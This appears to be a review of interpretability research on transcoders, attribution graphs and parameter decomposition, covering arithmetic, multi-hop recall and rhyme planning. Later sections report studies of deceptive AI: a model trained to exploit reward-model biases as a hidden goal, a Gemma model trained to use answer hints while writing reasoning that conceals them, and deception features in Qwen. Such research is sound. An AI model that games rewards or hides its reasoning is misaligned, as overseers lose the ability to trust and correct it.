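Hanna and colleagues couldn't establish how the layers work out which years are later. GPT-2 represents the years in numerical order, but removing the main dimensions of that ordering made little difference. They acknowledge that the layers might contain a memorised lookup table. The same circuit also produces wrong answers. When a prompt says that a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the circuit makes GPT-2 predict a later year.

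### The same task with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues reexamined the task with per-layer transcoders. On a single prompt, the most important paths ran through features in layer 10, and features in earlier layers activated these through head 1 in layer 9, a head that is also in the circuit found in previous work.

They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the layer-10 features whose activity varied most. These features respond to start years in a certain range and raise the model's scores for the years that follow. The strongest connections into them through head 1, calculated from the weights alone, came from features that respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

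Some of the agreement with the earlier circuit was almost inevitable, because a transcoder that reproduces layer 10's output will favour later years if layer 10 does. The connections from two-digit numbers are better evidence because they depend on the features' encoders, which could have learned to respond to the wrong inputs.

Dunefsky and colleagues also tested how many features the task needs. They kept a few of the transcoder's most variable features, set the rest to zero, and compared the result with keeping the same number of neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better, and a handful recovered most of the original performance, though even the complete transcoder didn't match the original layer. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. They suggest this may be because the feature boosts all the years by about the same amount. However, an equal boost to every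 year leaves their probabilities unchanged relative to one another, so the feature may lower performance indirectly, through layer 11.

A few detectors for ranges of years can therefore do most of layer 10's job, though the layer itself may do it differently.

### What a cross-layer transcoder changed

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire studied the greater-than task using a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small. The transcoder had 589,824 features, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers drew an attribution graph for a prompt about a war that started in 1711 and selected the 16 features with the largest direct effect on each of the ten most likely continuations. For about 100 start years, they measured how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output for every possible end year.

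Information in the graph flowed from the start year to the end of the sentence, as in the earlier circuit, and the most influential features favoured larger numbers. But many of the features behaved differently from the neurons:

- One feature in layer 8 strongly favours years above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It promotes 62 even if the war started in 1790.
- Another is active only for start years between 06 and 14, and another only for 11, which makes them look like entries in a lookup table.
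- One favours even years when the start year is odd. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair such as "pros and cons".
- One of the more influential features, ranked 14th out of 137, favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

Most of these differences don't show that the transcoder is wrong. Goodfire examined the features one at a time, and a single feature, like a single neuron, can only add a fixed pattern at varying strength. A fairer comparison would add the features' contributions together, as Hanna and colleagues did with ten neurons. Choosing features from a graph for 1711 also favours those that specialise in 11. Goodfire suggests that combining results from many prompts might give a circuit that is cleaner and closer to the original.

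The difference in layers is harder to explain. When Hanna and colleagues patched only layer 8's direct effect on the prediction, performance fell by 14%, but it fell by 39% when they patched its effects through later layers. For layer 10, performance fell by 56% when they patched the direct effect and by 16% when they patched the indirect one. Yet in the Goodfire graph, the strongest input to the answer "18" is a feature in layer 8. All nine features that the article describes are in layers 7 to 9 if features are numbered layer by layer, which is consistent with this one's number.

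We would expect this if the transcoder had attributed to early features some computation that later layers do, as in the Boolean network. It isn't proof, because the researchers chose the nine features by hand and reported no interventions. They could test this explanation by removing only what the layer-8 feature writes to layer 8 and checking whether GPT-2's layer 10 still writes the same thing. They also looked only at features at the end of the sentence, so they didn't check how the attention heads bring the start year there.

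### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Addition is unusual in that researchers can test every problem of a given size. They recorded when each feature was active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so within that range they didn't have to guess what it responds to. When they had looked only at ordinary text, they had mistaken a feature that responds to the last digits 6 and 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

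The graph shows parallel paths for solving the problem. On the ones-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, labelled "\_6 + \_9", which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the magnitude path, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead through similar pair features to a feature for sums of about 92. Another path works at a precision between these two. The paths combine near the end of the network to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

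Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "\_6 + \_9" lookup features because each works like an entry in an addition table. They also calculated connections from the weights alone, without choosing a prompt, and found the same arrangement. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

### Why a sum takes more than one step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature can't detect in one step that two numbers add up to 5, because of what they call the **parallelogram constraint**. This is why the model needs lookup features.

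A feature's input is a weighted sum. The first number therefore contributes some amount *p* and the second some amount *q*, and neither contribution depends on the other number. It follows that

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. Suppose the feature is active whenever its input is above zero, with any offset included in *p*. To detect sums of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, and the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5.

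A lookup feature avoids the problem. Suppose an ending of 6 in the first number and an ending of 9 in the second each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is active for 36 + 59 and for 16 + 29. Swapping the second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which have the same endings, so the feature should be active for them too. A later feature can then detect any sum ending in 5 by adding up the lookup features for all the pairs of endings that produce such a sum.

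The constraint always applies to transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues say it also applies to the model's neurons, because they too apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. But it doesn't apply to gated neurons like those in Llama, which multiply two weighted sums. Such a neuron could compute ReLU(*s* − 4.5) × (5.5 − *s*), where *s* is the sum of the two numbers. For whole numbers, this is positive only when *s* is 5.

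Even for ordinary neurons, the constraint shows only that there must be some intermediate step between the two numbers and a detector for their sum. A table of digit pairs could be that step, but the original network might use a different one.

### Why 91 and not 92

To test the paths in Haiku itself, Ameisen and colleagues again set the features in each box to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the ones-digit features for either number suppressed the whole ones-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact, including the features for a sum of about 92. Suppressing the magnitude features had the opposite effect. The direct edge to "\_6 + \_9" almost guaranteed the drop there, but it did not guarantee the drop further along the path or the survival of the other path.

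The result is also evidence that Haiku doesn't add by the method taught in school, where the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones. If it did, disrupting the ones digits should also have disturbed its estimate of the sum's size.

The answers themselves are harder to interpret. Haiku confidently answered 98 when the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", and it answered 91 when they suppressed those for "ends in 9". Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, since 9 + 9 = 18, but would give 92 in the second case, since 6 + 6 = 12. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise against reading much into the digits.

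The graph implies only that the answer will stay near 92 and that its last digit will probably be wrong. Both answers fit, but nothing in the graph implied that the model would add a digit to itself, so this is a modest success. If "last digit of the first number" is a variable in a correct abstraction of Haiku, changing it should produce a particular new answer. Making the features negative can't test this, because negative activation doesn't correspond to any digit. A stricter experiment would replace the features for "ends in 6" with those that a number ending in 4 activates, which should change the answer to 93.

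Suppressing features further along the path made the answer less precise. Suppressing "\_6 + \_9" spread Haiku's probability over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider range. This fits the idea that the remaining path supplies only the sum's approximate size.

### Addition seen through neurons and through dials

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons involved in arithmetic, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They swapped in activations from other problems to find which components matter. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance on their measure. About 200 neurons per layer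 were enough for each operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. Most neurons followed simple rules, or heuristics, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers, and that each heuristic pushes slightly towards the right answer.

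Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started instead from how models represent numbers. They describe the representation of a number as a helix, which combines a position along a line, for the number's size, with angles on four dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 respectively. They propose that models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which adds the angles. For example, to add 6 and 9 on the dial for last digits, where the marks are 36 degrees apart, the algorithm adds 216 degrees and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the mark for 5.

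In the model the paper analyses most closely, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The helix uses only nine numbers, one for the line and two for each of the four dials, yet at some layers it matches the model's internal state better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The paper finds a helix for the sum in all three models it studies.

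| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Llama 3 8B and three others | Three language models | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Units | Neurons | Lines and dials | Transcoder features |
| Remainders, such as the last digit | Neurons for even numbers and other remainders | Angles on dials | Lookup features, then "sum ends in 5" |
| Approximate size | Neurons for ranges | Position along a line | "About 30", then "sum of about 92" |
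| How the answer emerges | Many small pushes towards it | Later layers read a helix for the sum | Paths that meet in late layers |

In all three accounts, the model works with remainders and approximate sizes in parallel, rather than adding digit by digit with a carry. The researchers disagree about whether this is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it is not, and regard periodic representations as only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark see one algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues are somewhere in between, describing a "Graph of Heuristics" in which simple rules about the two numbers feed into more complex rules about the sum.

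Part of this disagreement may be a difference in description, since ten features for the ten possible last digits could represent the same state as one dial with ten marks. Other differences are harder to explain this way. Haiku has features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which Ameisen and colleagues point out dials can't describe. They also found almost no features that represent the complete answer before the very last layers, whereas a helix for the sum should contain the answer well before then. The transcoder could be splitting up a single representation, or Haiku could differ from the other models.

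### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement between two methods is persuasive when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a method reports parallel paths 90% of the time when they exist and 30% of the time when they don't. One positive result triples the odds that they exist, and a second positive result from an independent method with the same error rates triples them again. But if the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, its result adds nothing.

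The greater-than studies come closer to this ideal because they all examined GPT-2 small, and the first changed the network's own heads and layers. Their agreement on layer 10 and head 1 in layer 9 is therefore good evidence about GPT-2. The evidence would be stronger if the later researchers hadn't known the earlier result. Both later groups borrowed prompts and measurements from the first study, and a circuit is easier to find when you know what to look for. The disagreement about layers can't come from a difference between models, because all the studies used the same network.

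For addition, the agreement is weaker evidence about Haiku, because the other two studies examined different networks and their results would have been the same even if Haiku added in some unusual way. Those results make it more plausible that models trained on similar text arrive at similar methods, but only the interventions on Haiku test whether Haiku uses a similar method.

The methods also share some assumptions. Ameisen and colleagues plot features against the two numbers being added, a method they took from Nikankin and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined their types of heuristic, which may have imposed human ideas on the model. The task also makes similar findings likely. A sum has a last digit and a size however it is computed, so almost any unit that helps to predict the answer will correlate with one or the other.

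Agreement also supports only what the accounts share, which here is an abstraction in which the model handles remainders and size in parallel. The accounts map this abstraction onto different units, and one network can fit several explanations, so their agreement doesn't show which units are parts. The case for parts is strongest for the neurons in Llama, because they are components of the original network and silencing them affects the expected problems. It is weakest for Haiku's lookup features. Ameisen and colleagues present these as an addition to the neuron study's findings, so the agreement doesn't extend to them, and a transcoder would need something like them even if the original network didn't.

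## Claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku and later models

Nobody has an independent account of most of what a commercial language model does, so there is usually nothing to compare a graph with. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing on a range of such behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It claims, among other things, that Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of Texas, and that Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line.

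Both claims are based on a transcoder for Haiku that, according to Ameisen and colleagues, has 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. That error is nearly twice that of the best transcoder for the 18-layer research model, so we can't assume that Haiku's full replacement model matches Haiku's next token half the time, as the 18-layer model's replacement did.

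Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. Selecting these examples doesn't make the findings wrong, but they don't show how often Haiku uses the mechanisms.

### From Dallas to Austin

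Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin" and then to the answer. "Texas" and "say a capital" also have edges directly to the output, and some edges run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

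After settling the labels and groups, the researchers inhibited each box in Haiku itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

They also tried to replace the intermediate step. They took a set of "California" features from a graph for the same question about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places worked too, though the features for some places that aren't U.S. states had to be activated more strongly.

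These experiments all concern one question, so they don't give a success rate. Birardi and Paulo's swaps of state capitals come closest to giving one, but they used Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model.

Lindsey and colleagues word their conclusions about the replacement model and Haiku differently. They conclude from the graph that "the replacement model does in fact perform 'multi-hop reasoning'". They say there is evidence that Haiku, in this example, "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", alongside "shortcut" reasoning. In the paper's introduction they go further, saying that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" to decide its outputs.

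### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In the other case, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line first and finding a rhyme when it got to the end.

Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" leads to important features on the newline token, which marks the break before the second line. Features on the word "it" activate features for its rhyme sound. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the "rabbit" features promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. In a second graph, traced back from "like", the same "rabbit" features activate features for making a comparison.

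To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they intervened at the line break. They also had Haiku rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

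They then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. The line often no longer rhymed. For example, after a first line that ended in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the animal and not only the word.

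Lindsey and colleagues call the graph "consistent with the model planning potential completions ahead of time" and the results as a whole "compelling evidence for a planning mechanism". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say that either the transcoder missed the features in the other half or Haiku doesn't always plan.

### What each claim needs

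The two cases contain several kinds of claim, and a flaw in the transcoder doesn't affect them all equally.

| Kind of claim | Dallas | Poem | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction affects the output | Replacing "Texas" with "California" produces "Sacramento" | Adding "green" at the line break produces a line ending in "green" | An intervention on Haiku |
| One thing acts through another | "Dallas" leads to "Austin" through Texas | "Rabbit" leads to "like" through comparison features | An intermediate step that Haiku also takes |
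| There is no other cause | Haiku doesn't recall the answer directly | Haiku doesn't improvise the rhyme | A complete account |
| The mechanism is general | Haiku answers such questions in two steps | Haiku plans its rhymes | Units that recur across prompts |

**Steering.** The steering results would hold even if every feature label were wrong, because Haiku's own answers change when researchers add a feature's vector to its activations. But the results don't show what Haiku does normally. In the random sample of poems, adding a planned word worked 70% of the time, while the researchers found naturally active features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may therefore be able to use such a feature even in some poems where it wouldn't have activated one itself.

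Claims about routes are harder to establish. Suppressing a box changes some later features almost automatically, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on Haiku's output as the most important check. But the output alone doesn't show how much of the effect went through the intermediate step.

Suppose "Dallas" adds 4 points to the score for "Austin" directly and 1 point through an intermediate step, Texas. If Texas is replaced with California at its usual strength, "Austin" keeps 4 points and "Sacramento" gets 1, so the answer is still "Austin". At five times that strength, "Sacramento" gets 5 points and becomes the answer, even though Texas supplied only a fifth of the original score for "Austin". The swap shows that the intermediate step can change the answer, and the strength needed is a clue to how much that step normally matters.

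The "California" features also came from a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento", so some of them might promote that word without representing the state. Adding the same features to a question about the state's largest city would check this, since the answer should be "Los Angeles" if they represent California. Suppressing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its normal level would test the route itself. "Austin" should then recover to the extent that its support comes through "Texas".

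*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that cross-layer transcoders can turn several steps into one. This bias makes the claim about Texas more credible, because a step that still appears in the graph is less likely to come from it. The direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful, because the bias would produce such edges. The Gemma-2 (2B) graph in the 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues also contains both the Texas step and the direct edges. Finding the direct edges again with per-layer transcoders would be better evidence for them than finding them with another cross-layer transcoder.

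In the poem experiment, suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme, so something at the line break influences those words. The experiment doesn't show that this influence passes through the comparison features. To test that, someone would have to hold those features fixed and check whether "rabbit" still made "like" more probable.

Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that either mechanism is the only one, and the graphs couldn't support such a claim because error nodes and frozen attention leave too much unexplained. Successful steering can't establish this either, as another of their cases shows. They studied a model trained to have a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was for chocolate in recipes, and the model answered "Chocolate"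 when asked for the best ingredient in a soup.

In the graph, features for reward-model bias promoted this answer only weakly. Several stronger paths didn't depend on those features, and some started from features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A researcher who had run only that experiment could easily have concluded that the hidden goal was the main cause.

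**Generality.** Claiming that a model "routinely" does something requires evidence from many prompts, and different features often do the same job on different prompts, as they did for "during". The random sample of 25 poems is better evidence than the single question about Dallas, but it shows how Haiku responds to an added plan, not how often it has one.

Some features recur across prompts. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the boxes that the three graphs shared contained 27 features, and 20 of them were active in all three languages. Only 10 survived pruning in every graph, so comparing only the pruned graphs would have understated the overlap. The lookup feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also appeared outside arithmetic, in a citation where Haiku had to predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction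 to 1998. This is stronger support for a general mechanism than a similar-looking box on a second prompt, because the same feature had the predicted effect in a new context.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the generality they can detect as a lower bound, since a transcoder may split one mechanism into several features. That is fair, but this possibility doesn't establish that a mechanism is general where they find no shared unit.

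### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a later study of open models, defines planning more precisely. The model must have a representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token, which is called forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word, which is called backward planning. Being able to read a future word from the model's activations isn't enough, because the model might not use that information.

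A study of five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, used per-layer transcoders. In the main task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to output "an" before "accountant". All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did as well on the "an" cases, and the two smallest always output "a".

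The graphs contained features for the upcoming word, such as "accountant". Setting these to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the results.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, through the vector it writes, or through later layers. When they amplified the planning features while holding the other features fixed, the benefit mostly disappeared, so later layers have to respond for the plan to work. Because the experiment froze all the other features together, it doesn't show that the response comes from the "say an" features in the graph. It is still closer than a swap to the test needed for the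 Texas claim.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The larger models produced an exact rhyme more than half the time, but their graphs differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The graphs showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near its end, features for "near end of line" directed attention to the first line, which carried over the rhyme sound.

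To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The effect is larger than the 40% figure suggests, because the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only about 60% of the time without any steering.

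The test for backward planning compared lines written with and without steering. The researchers removed the last word of each line and had the steered model supply a new one. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme from it than from the unsteered line. It was equally likely to produce the rhyme from either. The test is rather crude, because many words can share a rhyme sound and a line could lead up to any of them. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that these models write towards a rhyme as Haiku seems to.

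The largest models showed some planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, a "say night" feature became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in 100 simple stories, larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to fit the word. However, few outputs were coherent and contained the word in a phrase that fit it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

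This supports the view that language models can represent an upcoming word and adjust an earlier one to suit it, but it doesn't confirm that they plan a whole line. The difference from Haiku might be due to capability, which would fit the improvement with size, but a trend within Qwen-3 can't establish what Haiku does.

### Steering at the line break in smaller models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the experiment that moved the steering from token to token. He used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, cross-layer transcoder and rhyme. In each combination, the effect was concentrated at one position, as in Haiku. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The effect was large enough to change the model's text in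 only two of the seven combinations.

Random features also had their strongest effect at the end, on words of their own, though the effect was far weaker. A peak at one position is therefore poor evidence of planning, because it may only be where a vector can most directly affect the next word.

If Haiku's "green" feature merely promoted the word "green", adding it just before the last word should have worked best. It worked only when added at the line break, several words earlier, so something later in the network must have used it.

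Jacopin also steered at the line break and let the model write the whole line. He did this for three of the seven combinations and for Gemma 2 2B with a second, larger transcoder, collecting 8,640 lines in all. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. In his models, the vector determined the next word but had no detectable effect on the end of the line, where the rhyme would fall.

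He had found the features by looking for decoder vectors that promote particular words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing a graph. His method might therefore have missed features that represent a plan, so he ran an experiment without a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied Gemma's entire state at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, and let it write the fourth line. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance.

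The copied states differed, so the line break contained some information about the third line's last word, but that information didn't affect which rhyme Gemma produced. Someone who had only decoded the word from the line break might have mistaken it for a plan.

Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where the finding holds, not a refutation, and says it shows nothing about Haiku. The patching experiment covers only one model, but it provides a useful test for larger models because it doesn't depend on the features or their labels.

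### When the original network has changed

Companies keep training their models, so a transcoder can soon become a copy of an older version. Singhal and Kumar tried to make use of this in *Believe it or Not* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model got 98% of the answers right with hints and 38% without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders that others had trained on the unmodified Gemma, and looked for places where these no longer reconstructed the activations well.

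The mismatch was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Singhal and Kumar interpret this as new computation that training added there. Another possible cause is that training changed an earlier layer, which then passed unfamiliar inputs to layers 20 to 23. The transcoders might do badly on those inputs even if layers 20 to 23 worked as before. Comparing the two models' weights would show which layers changed, and giving both versions of a layer the same inputs would show whether they respond differently.

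Finding no mismatch would be equally ambiguous. Suppose training changed only the attention heads, so that they carried the hint to the end of the prompt, where existing MLP layers used it. The old transcoders could still reconstruct those layers accurately, even though the model now did something new.

Two features were never active in the original model but were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned one. Singhal and Kumar describe them as candidate parts of a circuit for hiding the hint. The features could also be responding to a change in answer format, which would also be present on every prompt. Singhal and Kumar acknowledge that this problem affects the method as a whole. The signal specific to the hint was about a tenth of the total change, and the transcoders couldn't separate reading a hint from harmless changes in format.

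This also weakens the study's strongest conclusion, that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. The study's claimed proof is that the pattern of mismatch was very similar for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. But we would expect a high correlation if format accounted for most of the change. For example, if both patterns contained the same change in format, and each also had its own unrelated variation a tenth as large, the correlation would be 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99, even though the hint-specific parts had nothing in common.

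An auditor can therefore use a mismatch to decide where to look. Before claiming that a particular computation is responsible, they would still have to change it in the fine-tuned model and check whether the model stopped using the hint or began to mention it.

### Audits and system cards

An auditor can report a harmful mechanism with evidence about that mechanism alone, but declaring a model safe requires knowing that there is nothing else to find. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against exaggerating how ready their method is for safety audits. They see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation, and say that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

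Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. The detection rate in this example is hypothetical. The method succeeds on a quarter of prompts, but that isn't a detection rate, and a hidden goal might be easier or harder to find than the mechanism behind a typical answer.

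Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used attribution graphs to look for deception in Qwen3-4B. They identified deception-related features and found that steering them shifted the model predictably between deceptive and non-deceptive answers. They write that their findings "suggest that deception emerges from internal model mechanisms" and say transcoders could be useful for monitoring and early detection. The steering result is a finding about Qwen itself, but it doesn't establish how well the features would detect deception. That depends on how often they are active when the model deceives someone and how often they are inactive when it doesn't.

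Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes the model and the company's tests of it. Anthropic says that as part of its alignment assessment it "experimented with" interpretability methods "as practical tools", including attribution graphs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features. Here it presents the graphs as one of several tools it was trying out, and does not claim that they give a complete account of the model.

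*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and researchers use gradients to estimate which features influence the model's behaviour. These estimates can help researchers choose which features to steer, but unlike an attribution graph, they don't trace how one feature leads to the next.

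## Components that add up to the original weights, and networks trained to be sparse

A transcoder's features are outside the network they describe, so researchers have to link each feature to something in that network before they can call it a part. Two other approaches start closer to the original network. One divides up its weights, and the other trains a new network with so few connections that people can read its neurons directly.

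### Dividing up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to split a network's weights into parameter components. Each component is a list of numbers as long as the full list of weights, and the components add up to the original weights. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but a single component could contain all of them.

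Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any given input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, so it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

They call the first requirement faithfulness, which gives the word yet another meaning. The requirement is stricter than matching outputs, so even a transcoder with no error would fail it.

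The training method estimates how much each component matters on an input, runs the network with only the most important ones, and adjusts these until the output matches the full network's. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for large models.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix *W* separately into subcomponents:

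*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far its input points along *v* and outputs *u* scaled by that amount. The two vectors resemble a transcoder feature's encoder and decoder, but a subcomponent has no threshold of its own, and the original network's neurons still supply the nonlinear steps. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

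A second trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance *g* on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. Training rewards outputs that stay the same whatever the masks are, and it penalises high importances. A subcomponent should therefore get a low importance only if the network can do without all or any fraction of it.

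### Why adding up isn't enough

Anyone can make a set of components add up to the original weights by including the remainder as one more component. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this to construct a bogus decomposition. For every input in the training data, they imagine a component that gives the right output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network works. The last component is the original weights minus all the others. The result is a lookup table, even though its components add up exactly to the original weights and each input needs only one of them.

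The masks are meant to rule this out. On any one input, the lookup table's components for all the other inputs count as unimportant, so switching them on shouldn't change the output. But switching on thousands of unrelated components would ruin the output. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the method to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The method is stricter than the game because every combination of unimportant components has to be removable, whereas two Jenga blocks may each be removable alone but not together.

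Random masks are unlikely to produce the most damaging combination, so the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for masks that make the output as wrong as possible.

Even without a lookup table, the same weights can be divided exactly in more than one way. For example, a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged can be divided into one component that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It can also be divided into one component for what the numbers share and one for how they differ. Given (1, 0), these last two produce (½, ½) and (½, −½), which also add up to (1, 0). If only one number is ever nonzero at a time, the copying division needs one component per input and the other needs two, so the copying division better meets the second requirement. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, the reverse is true. The best division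 therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

Sometimes the inputs don't settle which division to use either. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 small circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share neurons, and the matrices for the eight circuits in a group add up to a single subcomponent. Dividing the network into 8 subcomponents or into 64 gives parts that sum to the weights, and either division needs one subcomponent at a time, so the penalty on importance can't be used to choose between them.

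Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the 64 because each does only one job, so they add a second penalty that rises faster than the number of times a subcomponent is needed. If a batch of text uses each of the eight circuits in a group once, the penalty is 8 × log₂(9), or about 25, for the merged subcomponent, and a total of 8 × log₂(2), or 8, for eight separate ones. They aren't confident that this is the best penalty, and they say that finding a general measure of simplicity is an open problem.

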